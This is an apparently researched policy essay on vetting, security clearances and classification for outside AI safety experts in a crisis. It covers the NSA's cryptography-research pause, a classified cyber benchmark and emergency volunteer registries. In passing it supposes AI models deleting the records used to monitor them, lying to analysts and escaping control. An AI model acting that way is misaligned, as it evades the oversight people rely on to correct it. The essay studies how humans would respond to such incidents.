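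Ding was sentenced to one year less a day in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). He is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

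A background check in 2019 could hardly have predicted a theft that began three years later. Monitoring had a better chance of catching Ding, since he copied files for months, but he went undetected until late 2023. If an unskilled thief can take that much from a company with Google's resources, other companies have good reason to limit what new employees can copy. The light sentence may also weaken the deterrent, although losing a career and facing two and a half years of prosecution would still deter most people.

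Companies fear their competitors as well as foreign governments. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, downloaded thousands of files before he left in 2016 to found a company that Uber then bought. Google's sister company Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one file and received a pardon in 2021. A company that borrows a rival's engineer in a crisis could face a similar lawsuit if the engineer brings one of the rival's confidential documents, even if nobody asked for it.

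### The dispute over OpenAI's safety researchers

Secrecy can also make staff afraid to talk to the outsiders they are supposed to work with. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's first confirmation of the dismissals. OpenAI and the researchers agree that the stated reason was information handling, but disagree about almost everything else.

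OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement on 9 October, it called this a "significant breach of trust", according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). The company insists that the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. It has not published the messages or documents involved.

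ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, summarizes the researchers' side, which they gave in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

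Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to make an investigation more thorough, and a company can enforce a real rule more eagerly against people who annoy it. OpenAI may have legal reasons for withholding the messages, but without them outsiders can't tell whether the three gave away something harmful.

OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information (The Decoder, *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner later said the alleged leak was a safety document he had sent to three outside researchers for comments, after removing what he thought was sensitive. That year OpenAI also dropped agreements that had threatened departing staff with losing their shares if they criticised the company.

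The three researchers say they fear that the handling of their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement inside OpenAI. If they are right, this could slow an emergency response. Suppose the university researcher asks an engineer at the company why a certain log file is missing. If the engineer remembers what happened in October 2026, he may ask a lawyer before replying, which could delay a one-minute answer by two days.

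A company could reduce this problem by writing down, before anyone starts, which subjects staff may discuss with a named outsider and who can decide unclear cases at night or at weekends. US trade-secret law protects people who confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected crime, and California's AI law protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Neither law gives employees a general right to share company secrets with an outside evaluator.

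### Would one company accept another's vetting?

There seems to be no public agreement under which one leading AI company accepts another's vetting, although people often move between these companies. In January 2026, three members of the founding team of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up, left to join OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI already knew all three because it had employed them before. A company that borrowed someone it didn't know from a rival would have to vet that person itself or trust a vetting process it had never seen.

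AI companies would have trouble comparing their checks even if they were willing to. Government agencies share adjudicative guidelines and a database and still repeat each other's work, and AI companies have neither. OpenAI could tell Anthropic that an engineer had passed its screening, but Anthropic would not know whether that meant a credit report or a week of interviews. Describing the screening in more detail might reveal how OpenAI detects insider threats, which it has good reason to keep secret.

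Competition law makes it risky for AI companies to share some kinds of vetting results. In 2010, the Justice Department accused Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies of agreeing not to approach each other's staff with job offers, and the companies settled. If AI companies kept a joint list of people to turn away, it could look like another agreement to restrict hiring, and a mistake on the list could end somebody's career. Telling one company that an engineer has passed a check should be much safer if he consents and it is for one emergency. An independent vetting firm could share these results for all the companies, but US law would require it to let people see and dispute the reports about them.

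Trade-secret law also makes it harder to borrow an engineer from a rival. Even an honest engineer remembers his employer's secrets, so his company may refuse to lend him. Lawyers could agree on a list of forbidden subjects and give him a separate laptop, but that would take time. A university researcher or an organisation such as METR would be easier to bring in, since rivals have less to fear from someone who does not build competing models.

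American nuclear power plants have dealt with much the same problem. They bring in hundreds of temporary workers whenever they shut down to refuel, and many of those workers go from plant to plant. Federal rules set a common vetting standard and require plant operators to share the information that other plants need, so a new plant can rely on much of the earlier work and check only what has changed. This depends on a regulator that can inspect the vetting at every plant. AI companies could agree on a common form and a shared database on their own, but they would find it harder to verify that everyone was following the rules.

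### Can the government help companies vet people?

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) directs the War and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI technologies. These may include help with vetting personnel. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the partnerships are voluntary.

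Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop the partnerships. It is unclear whether any company has received help with vetting since then. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers criticised its approach as "ad-hoc". If vetting is part of this work, the results may stay secret.

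The memorandum does not define help with vetting. Officials could train a company's security staff, advise it on which posts need deeper checks, or warn it about a particular person. The most valuable help would be to check a company's recruits against government records, since the company can't do that itself. But the memorandum applies only as far as existing law allows, and private employers generally can't get FBI criminal-history checks without a specific law like those for nuclear plants and banks. Congress might therefore have to pass such a law before an AI company could send the researcher's fingerprints to the FBI.

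Government help with vetting could also slow companies down. If officials took three weeks to answer each request, a company that could otherwise have admitted someone in a few days might feel obliged to wait, particularly if it would have to explain any later theft. It might also refuse more people with foreign relatives, whom officials tend to regard as a greater risk. The company could reduce the delay by letting new staff start on less sensitive material while the government searched its records.

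## Would AI safety work in a crisis need classified access?

Most AI safety work in a crisis would not need classified access, as long as private companies build the leading models. An outsider investigating why a model misbehaved mainly needs the company's permission to see its files. Work on foreign spies, nuclear weapons or the government's own cyber tests needs a clearance. In December 2026, officials were also considering clearances for some research that companies do on their own.

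### The case that a company's permission is enough

Suppose an unreleased model starts deleting the records that its developers use to monitor it. The university researcher would want the model's weights, transcripts of what it did, and perhaps its training data, all of which belong to the company. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order that governs most classified information, lets officials classify information only if the government owns or controls it, produced it, or had it produced. A Top Secret clearance would give her no right to see the company's files, but the company could open them to her the same day.

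Her methods aren't secret either. Most research on how to test, interpret and control AI models appears in public papers. METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in by agreement with OpenAI, and nothing public suggests that its staff needed clearances.

Companies have also published research with obvious uses for spies. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack threatened systems in use.

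Requiring clearances could make a safety crisis worse. If a fault affects several companies' models, engineers at each company need to know about it, but most probably have no clearance. Uncleared scientists can't check a classified finding, and the citizenship rule would exclude some of the people who understand the model best.

### The case that a clearance would often be necessary

When an AI model is stolen, the company's files can show how the thieves got in, but perhaps not who they were or where the copy is now. If a foreign intelligence service is responsible, the best evidence may be an intercepted message. An adviser who hasn't seen it could do harm, for instance by telling the company to block a server that the National Security Agency (NSA) is secretly watching.

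A model can also misbehave inside a classified system. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, directs officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The NSA and the military's Cyber Command are studying how to run leading commercial models on the most highly classified systems, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. If a model on one of those systems lied to an intelligence analyst, its transcripts would contain classified questions and documents. A researcher would need a Top Secret clearance and SCI approval to read them, even if she were asking an ordinary scientific question about why models lie.

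To judge whether a model's instructions for building a weapon would work, somebody has to know what a working design looks like. A tester without that knowledge may only be able to say that the instructions sound convincing.

The examples in favour of company permission also come from incidents where companies ran the response themselves. In a crisis that threatened the public, officials would probably be more involved and bring their classified information with them.

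### Which tasks need which access?

The two arguments are partly about different emergencies. Agencies don't publish how they would classify each task, so the levels in this table are estimates.

| Task | Access probably needed | Who can grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a fault in a released model | Public | No permission needed beyond the terms of use |
| Studying why an unreleased model misbehaved | Company-confidential | The company |
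| Tracing how thieves copied the weights | Company-confidential, plus Secret for some government threat reports | The company, and the agency that holds the reports |
| Testing whether a model helps with biological weapons | Company-confidential, or Secret and above if testers use government threat assessments | The company or the agency that runs the test |
| Testing for detailed nuclear weapons knowledge | Restricted Data, with a Q clearance | The Energy Department |
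| Working on the government's cyber benchmark | Classified, at an unpublished level | The NSA and its partner agencies |
| Advising on a continuing attack by a foreign service | Top Secret/SCI | The agencies that hold the intelligence |

Agencies can often move part of a task to a lower classification level. Intelligence reports sometimes include a "tearline", below which the author repeats the main facts without revealing how the agency learned them. The company might learn from this text which account the thieves used, without seeing the intercepted message that identified it. The researcher could then examine the account's activity without a clearance. However, somebody with a clearance still has to write the text, and may not know which technical detail the researcher needs.

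The number of clearances also depends on how the team is organised. When three members of a team of 20 need intelligence reports, the agency has to clear three people if those three work separately, but all 20 if the whole team attends the same classified briefing.

Testing AI models for nuclear risks shows how a few cleared people can support a larger uncleared team. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge in 2024. Its specialists then gave the company a list of warning signs that uncleared staff could use. Anthropic's engineers turned the list into an automatic filter without having to learn how to design a bomb. In early tests, the filter distinguished worrying questions from harmless ones with about 96 percent accuracy.

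It is harder to say whether biological tests would need classified access. Much of the relevant science is in ordinary journals, and companies already hire biologists to test their models. But the government may know which techniques a particular terrorist group has tried, and a test based on that knowledge could well be classified.

### The classified cyber benchmark

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The agencies also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

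The order also called for a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. A developer can ask the government whether its model is above the threshold and give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Officials have good reasons to keep such a benchmark secret. The tests may use real, unfixed software flaws or techniques that American spies still rely on. Developers could also train their models to do well or badly on a published test. But secrecy makes the threshold hard for outsiders to criticise. Suppose the NSA decides that a model is too dangerous to release and the company disagrees. A researcher without a clearance could run her own cyber tests, but she couldn't see whether the official test was fair. The order lets officials share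 assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide whether to share them.

The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order itself did not define a covered frontier model, and that the scheme would have gaps if major developers declined to join. By late August, the NSA had a key role in the testing programme. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were participating (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

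The agency may have more influence than the order suggests. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported for the news site Axios that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models, but he named none and did not explain how officials enforced these decisions. If the report is right, companies may be complying to avoid formal regulation or keep government business. Tucker reported in August that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures, and also described companies pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts.

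Nobody outside the talks can tell whether those secret measures are classified or merely confidential. If only a non-disclosure agreement protects them, the parties could show them to an outside expert within hours. If they are classified, she would first need at least temporary eligibility for access.

The choice of agency also affects how many testers need clearances. OpenAI and others have argued that a civilian agency should evaluate models, according to Horizon. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, which already has voluntary agreements with leading developers. A civilian centre could do much of its work with company-confidential information and use a smaller cleared team for the rest. The guide also names the three nuclear weapons laboratories as possible sites for classified tests, since they have the facilities and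 weapons expertise.

In October 2026, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies. Few people in the first three groups are likely to have clearances, so some of the task force's work will presumably have to be unclassified. Clayton also sets the government's clearance rules. In an emergency, he could decide both what help the task force needs and how flexibly agencies can grant access to the people who could provide it.

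### The dispute over cryptography research

Codebreaking gave the clearest sign that private AI research might need clearances. From the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to VandeHei, and the administration asked them to pause.

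On 2 December, the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had found problems with some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that a separate NSA notice on the same day called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Both descriptions could be accurate if an attack would still take a lot of time or computing power.

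The next day, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The agency had made the request some weeks earlier, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement on 5 December. They said researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on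 widely used cryptography. The statement did not mention a pause. It cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

On 6 December, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering much stricter rules that could require US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit how commercial users can use AI to find weaknesses, and give the NSA the first look at any significant result. The report, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two anonymous sources. They said that three companies, including Google and Anthropic, had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Google's work had nearly stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

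Two days later, the NSA replied that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". It said it was helping the companies defend against foreign spies targeting their technology and staff. In the passages quoted in *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms to defend against foreign spies* (The Straits Times, 2026), the NSA doesn't address the clearance proposal or deny that it asked for a pause.

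Some kind of pause very probably took place. Several news organisations reported one, and Constantin notes in *NSA weighs security clearances for AI cryptography work, Reuters reports* (2026) that The Information had reported earlier that OpenAI was keeping its AI away from encryption-breaking mathematics. The companies' statement doesn't contradict these reports, because a company can pause work on new attacks while it continues to study old ones or helps replace weak systems. It is less clear how complete the pause was, as VandeHei could not establish whether every company had agreed to it.

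### Would a clearance rule for cryptographers work?

The rule might not take effect. Reuters could not determine whether the NSA meant its proposals as formal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply.

There is a stronger case for restricting this research than most other AI research. A weakness in the mathematics of encryption can affect banks, hospitals and armies at once, and replacing the encryption takes years. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Restrictions would be easiest to justify for a limited period, while organisations replace their vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027.

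Ordinary clearances would take too long for that schedule. If a company cryptographer had applied on 8 December 2026 and waited the average 243 days for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance, she would have received it on 8 August 2027, after both companies' planned finish dates. An interim clearance could let her start much sooner, but her employer might also need government approval to do classified work.

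The restrictions could also shrink the lead they are meant to protect. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese AI models only 90 days behind American ones. If the same gap applied to cryptography and Chinese researchers kept working, the American lead would have fallen to about a month. This estimate is rough, because a general lag between models is weak evidence of the lag in one branch of mathematics. But it shows why Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody could keep "a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports similar opposition from large companies and independent experts, who argued that the controls would hurt national security.

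Foreign staff would lose the most if AI safety work were classified. According to one source, some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and then be barred from reading it. They would still remember it, so the rule would do more to stop them from continuing the research than to keep the secret from them.

Defenders also need this research to know which systems to replace first and whether the replacements are sound. If only a small cleared team can look for weaknesses, it may miss one that a larger group would have found.

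### How private research can become classified

Under Executive Order 13526, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces, commissions or controls, so the NSA can't classify a company's discovery just because it would be useful to an enemy. The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. That rule should protect most work on why models deceive people or ignore instructions, but it offers less protection to work on codebreaking.

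Private work can still come under government secrecy rules in several ways:

- **Contracts.** An agency that pays for research can require the company to treat the results as classified.
- **Shared information.** If the NSA tells a company which military systems depend on a weak algorithm, the company must protect any document that repeats this. Its original mathematics doesn't automatically become classified, although separating the two may be difficult.
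- **Patent secrecy orders.** When someone applies for a patent, the patent office can forbid the inventor to disclose the invention if a defence agency objects. A company can avoid this risk by not applying.
- **Voluntary agreements.** A company can promise to let only cleared staff work on a subject, even if the law doesn't require it. The NSA's proposals could take this form.

In 1987, the US Army obtained a patent secrecy order covering work by three Israeli cryptographers on a way to prove one's identity without revealing a secret. The researchers had already presented the work publicly, and the government withdrew the order after other scientists objected.

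Officials can also restrict information without classifying it. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to limit foreign access to one advanced AI model, according to Horizon. Export controls can stop a company from sharing technology with foreign staff, even in the United States, while letting uncleared citizens work on it. Using them in an emergency would be much faster than clearing every American on the team, but they would still exclude the researcher's Canadian colleague unless he had a green card or the company had a licence to share the technology with him.

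### Nuclear secrets that nobody has to classify

Nuclear weapons information is the main exception to the ordinary rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of material for them, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released the data. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it.

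On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, an AI model could create Restricted Data. Suppose a company asks its model to solve a problem in weapons physics, and the model combines public papers into a correct design detail that the government has never released. The transcript might then be Restricted Data, and the employee who read it might not be authorized to see it. The company would have trouble finding out, because it would need someone with a Q clearance to say whether the answer was correct. This is a good reason to arrange tests of models' nuclear weapons knowledge with the Energy Department before a crisis.

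The government has rarely tested the rule against private parties. In 1979, it persuaded a judge to stop The Progressive magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The author had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule violates freedom of speech. In 2001, the Energy Department classified parts of a laser method for enriching uranium developed by a private Australian company, but the company was cooperating with the US and Australian governments.

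The rule also covers only nuclear subjects, not biological weapons, cyberattacks, encryption or AI itself. Most nuclear physics is public, so a model that explains fission to a student creates no problem. Congress could pass a similar law for dangerous AI research, but it would be much harder to apply. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and have few civilian uses, while the same AI method may improve both a hacking tool and a medical assistant.

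### What would a government-run project change?

If the government took over the development of the most advanced AI, it would own or control the weights, the training data and the safety research, so the main legal limit on classifying them would disappear. Officials could still keep much of the work open, as they did with the Apollo Moon landings, but a project designed to stay ahead of China would probably be secret.

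In 2024, a congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at all kinds of mental work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) examines how to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it would be wise. She suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct industry for national defence, to gain control of the necessary computing power. Outside researchers might then have no comparable model to study.

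The takeover could create a clearance emergency. Suppose the project absorbed 5,000 employees of AI companies, none of them cleared. At the average pace, each would wait 146 days for a decision, even though DCSA could handle the extra cases (5,000 Top Secret-level investigations are about 13 days' work at its 2025 rate). Officials would have to lock out the people who run the models, give them all interim clearances, or let them keep working uncleared. If a third were not citizens, about 1,670 people would need an exception to stay. Locking employees out could leave too few people who understood a dangerous model.

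Secrecy would not have to slow people down once they had clearances. Hastings-Woodhouse points to CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, it cut the time for critical messages to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. A similar system could quickly warn a project's leaders about a dangerous model, because everyone who received the warning would already have a clearance.

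Independent criticism would be harder to arrange in a secret project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with the power to stop training, an internal audit team, and a channel through which staff could dispute safety decisions. The board members and auditors would all need clearances, and the project's leaders might influence who got them. Today, a company could let an engineer who believed that a model was about to escape show the evidence to a university researcher. In a secret project, that would be illegal unless the researcher already had a clearance and officials agreed that she had a need to know.

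## What do registries of emergency health volunteers show about vetting in advance?

Checking volunteers before a disaster saves time, but it does not ensure that they get assignments. American states began building registries of doctors, nurses and other health workers in the early 2000s, so that hospitals could call in people whose qualifications officials had already checked. During the COVID-19 pandemic, New York checked volunteers' licences automatically, yet only about 8 percent of volunteers had an assignment by 7 April 2020. The university researcher could face similar delays after her vetting. Her vetting would also take far longer than a licence check, because AI safety has no licence for officials to check.

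### The volunteers hospitals could not use

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, huge numbers of health workers offered to help New York City's hospitals. According to Government Technology's *Reporting for Duty*, the hospitals could not use them because the government had no efficient, standard way to confirm their identities, qualifications or workplaces.

Congress responded with a 2002 law that created the Emergency System for Advance Registration of Volunteer Health Professionals (ESAR-VHP). Each state or territory runs its own registry, and the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the federal health department, sets the standards. A nurse who registers gives her contact details, her licence number and its expiry date. Officials then check her identity, her licence and any hospital privileges (permission to treat patients at a particular hospital).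 The registries cover 20 professions, from doctors to veterinarians, and may also accept students and retired people, according to ASPR's *About ESAR-VHP*.

Officials use the results to put each volunteer into one of four levels, which GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2020) describes:

| Credential level | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | People who currently treat patients in a hospital |
| 2 | People who currently treat patients elsewhere, such as in clinics or nursing homes |
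| 3 | People who meet the basic requirements to practise in their state |
| 4 | People with useful health training but no current licence, such as students and some retired doctors |

A hospital short of intensive-care staff can ask for Level 1 volunteers, while an emergency shelter might manage with a nursing student at Level 4. The levels measure qualifications and recent practice, but not whether a volunteer is honest or will turn up. Some states, including Colorado, also check volunteers' backgrounds.

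The registries took years to build. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* found in 2008 that 15 of the 20 states it reviewed had begun to register volunteers electronically. Some volunteers were reluctant to join a national database because they feared officials would send them to another state, according to Washington Technology's *States move swiftly to register medical volunteers* (2008). In 2020 the state systems still could not communicate with each other, though they used the same definitions. A nurse can also belong to several volunteer groups, so more than one may be counting on her for the same disaster.

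### What registration leaves unsettled

A doctor's licence normally covers only the state that issued it. All 50 states have joined a compact that recognises the licences of state-employed health workers sent by other states, but the compact doesn't cover volunteers from private hospitals. As of April 2020, 12 states and the District of Columbia lacked sufficient legal authority to send such volunteers across state lines, according to GAO.

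After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, a mobile hospital with 113 beds travelled for 30 hours from North Carolina, then waited for several days on a gravel lot 70 miles north of New Orleans because Louisiana officials would not let it deploy. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act* (2007), a model law for states to adopt, cites this case. Under the Act, a volunteer who has a valid licence in one state and has joined a suitable registry can work in another state during a declared emergency, without that state first issuing a special order.

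The American College of Surgeons' *Uniform Emergency Volunteer Health Practitioners Act* lists eighteen states and the District of Columbia as having adopted the Act. New York and California are not among them. Many states without the Act relaxed their rules by emergency order in the spring of 2020. This worked, but the orders came only after patients had begun to arrive.

Volunteers also worry that patients will sue them. The Uniform Law Commission could not find good data on how many people this deters. Some victims' advocates argued that volunteers come anyway and that patients rarely sue. The commission gave states two options, neither of which covers gross negligence or deliberate harm. One protects volunteers from claims of ordinary negligence and the organisations that use them from paying for that negligence. The other relies on an existing federal law that protects unpaid volunteers.

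Volunteers who fall ill need protection too. The Act offers them the host state's workers' compensation if they have no other cover. ProPublica's *New York wants health workers to join the fight against COVID-19* describes a volunteer whose own insurance had a deductible of nearly $8,000. An official phoned to promise that the city's public hospitals would cover her care, but she had nothing in writing and was still weighing the risk.

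Employers can also be an obstacle. Registration does not oblige anyone to serve, and ASPR's *Information for Health Organizations and Employers* notes that volunteers can talk to their employer before they accept a call, and that many feel guilty about leaving colleagues with extra work. In a pandemic, employers may need the volunteers' skills themselves, just as an AI company might need its own security engineers if a fault affected the whole industry.

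### Starting work before the checks finish

The Act also leaves each hospital free to decide who may treat its patients. Hospitals normally review a doctor's training, work history and references before granting privileges, which often takes months. In a disaster they can move much faster. The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, lets them grant emergency privileges to individual doctors. The doctor must show at least a medical licence and photo identification (Iserson, 2020, *Augmenting the Disaster Healthcare Workforce*). Hospitals usually also ask for personal details and proof of malpractice insurance. The chief executive normally approves the request after the head of the medical staff recommends it.

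The commission's standards have traditionally required the hospital to supervise the volunteer and, if possible, to confirm her licence with the issuing body within 72 hours. A surgeon could therefore be assisting at operations within hours of arriving, before the hospital has confirmed her licence.

This resembles an interim clearance. A licence shows that a doctor may practise medicine, and a hospital then grants her privileges that determine what she may do in its operating theatres. The distinction is similar to the one between eligibility and access in security clearance.

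The hospital can finish its checks in three days because most of the information is already in one place. In 2020 the Federation of State Medical Boards gave hospitals free use of a database covering the training, licences and disciplinary records of more than a million doctors and physician assistants. The government's clearance databases cover only people it has already vetted, so they would not help vet a newcomer.

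Even full vetting in advance does not guarantee a fast response. Members of the federal government's Disaster Medical Assistance Teams are already approved for particular procedures and can legally work in any state where the government sends them. Iserson reports that in some cases these teams still took at least 10 days to arrive and start work, partly because of red tape.

### Hurricane Katrina

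The state registries were new when hurricanes Katrina and Rita hit the Gulf Coast in 2005. They still sent more than 8,300 health professionals, according to Government Technology. The magazine does not explain who counted them or how many people had registered, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the registries worked.

Other accounts describe many volunteers whose skills went unused. Colorado took in more than 5,000 evacuees and had hundreds of volunteer nurses but no way to verify their qualifications. According to the Uniform Law Commission, some doctors and nurses near the disaster waited in long queues or did general labour instead of treating patients. *Disaster medical response* (2006), an article for family doctors, likewise found that most volunteers met officials who were overwhelmed by offers of help. It noted that a disaster area first needs safety and basic public health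 measures, so some of these volunteers may have been of little use early on. None of these accounts compares how quickly registered and unregistered volunteers got to work.

### New York and California in the pandemic

New York's governor appealed for medical help in March 2020, and 89,456 people had volunteered by 7 April. Only 7,000 had an assignment, according to a Washington Post report in The Independent. A state database checked their licences automatically, but individual hospitals had to request people, train them, assign shifts and settle their pay.

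George Weinhouse, a retired anaesthetist, was still waiting weeks after he signed up. Jess Schneider, a nurse, drove 38 hours from Idaho for a start date of 30 March, then waited another week for her first shift. Each nurse on her ward had about a dozen patients, compared with roughly four in her previous jobs, even though the state had a surplus of volunteers.

By the end of April, 96,000 people had signed up, and New York had connected more than 12,000 of them with hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities. State officials could not say how many were working, according to *Most enlistees not eligible to join California Health Corps* (Thompson, 2020).

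Hospitals that hired temporary staff had similar trouble. *Community Hospital Response to COVID-19 Outbreak* describes a New York hospital that hired 41 travel nurses, who take short contracts around the country. Because of licensing, medical clearance and hiring rules, the first of them could not start clinical work until 9 April, five days after the hospital's daily count of new cases peaked. The hospital later had too many emergency staff for the patients who remained. Some transfers went better. The AAMC, the association of American medical schools, reported that after the governor let out-of-state staff work in New York, one hospital's credentialing office dealt directly with another's.

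About 93,000 people had signed up as health volunteers in California by May 2020, but Thompson reports that 60,000 of them had no valid licence. Another 20,000 or so never completed an application, even after a reminder. About 10,500 reached the final review, and by then the state had cleared 4,900.

The first 233 members of California's health corps went to an emergency hospital in a Sacramento sports arena, where the state paid them for more than a week to wait for patients. The arena treated nine people in ten weeks. By January 2021, when the state's hospitals were overwhelmed, only 14 corps members were working, according to KTVU's *California is desperate, but volunteer health corps dwindles* (2021).

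That number makes the corps look worse than it was. About 850 people had joined, and the state had sent out 300 early in the pandemic, 450 in the summer and 530 in the autumn. But many early volunteers had returned to their jobs or studies by the winter, and others lacked the intensive-care skills that hospitals wanted. One retired doctor said he might have come back if someone had told him about a particular need, but he had received only mass emails. The state's spokesman said staff contacted individual members by phone and email every day.

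### Brazil's register

Brazil built its register of health professionals in about a month and opened it in April 2020. Professional councils supplied lists of their members, so the health ministry could check each person's registration against them. By February 2022, about 1,008,000 of the country's 5.2 million health professionals had registered, 371,275 were willing to work in remote areas, and some 157,755 had gone to places short of staff, according to Celuppi, Lima and colleagues (2022), in *Recruiting health professionals to the COVID-19 response, Brazil*.

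This is by far the largest deployment among these cases, but registration rates varied widely by profession. About 87 percent of physiotherapists and occupational therapists registered, compared with 7 percent of doctors and 7 percent of nurses. Celuppi and colleagues developed the system or worked for the health ministry, so they had an interest in its success. Their study had no comparison group, and some of the 157,755 people might have found the same jobs without the register.

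### The register Israel planned for an earthquake

Israel came closest to preparing for the problem it later faced. Its health ministry had spent 18 months planning a register of foreign doctors in case of a major earthquake. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the army called up so many reservists that some hospital departments lost up to a third of their staff. The ministry opened its online form on 9 October, before the system was finished, and interest peaked within 72 hours.

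By August 2025, 7,032 doctors had registered and 453 had worked in Israeli hospitals, according to *The implementation of a national registry for international medical volunteers* (Mendlovic, Keynan and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals asked only for the specialists they needed, so the low share is not a sign of failure. They took on about 20 percent of the general and trauma surgeons but 2 percent of the family doctors.

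After a hospital requested a doctor, officials checked the doctor's home licence and specialist certificate. They issued a permit to work only at that hospital, usually for six months, and the hospital could cancel it at any time. The doctor didn't need to take the Israeli licensing exam but had to work under a local head of department. Doctors from countries without online records, such as Russia, often could not get a permit.

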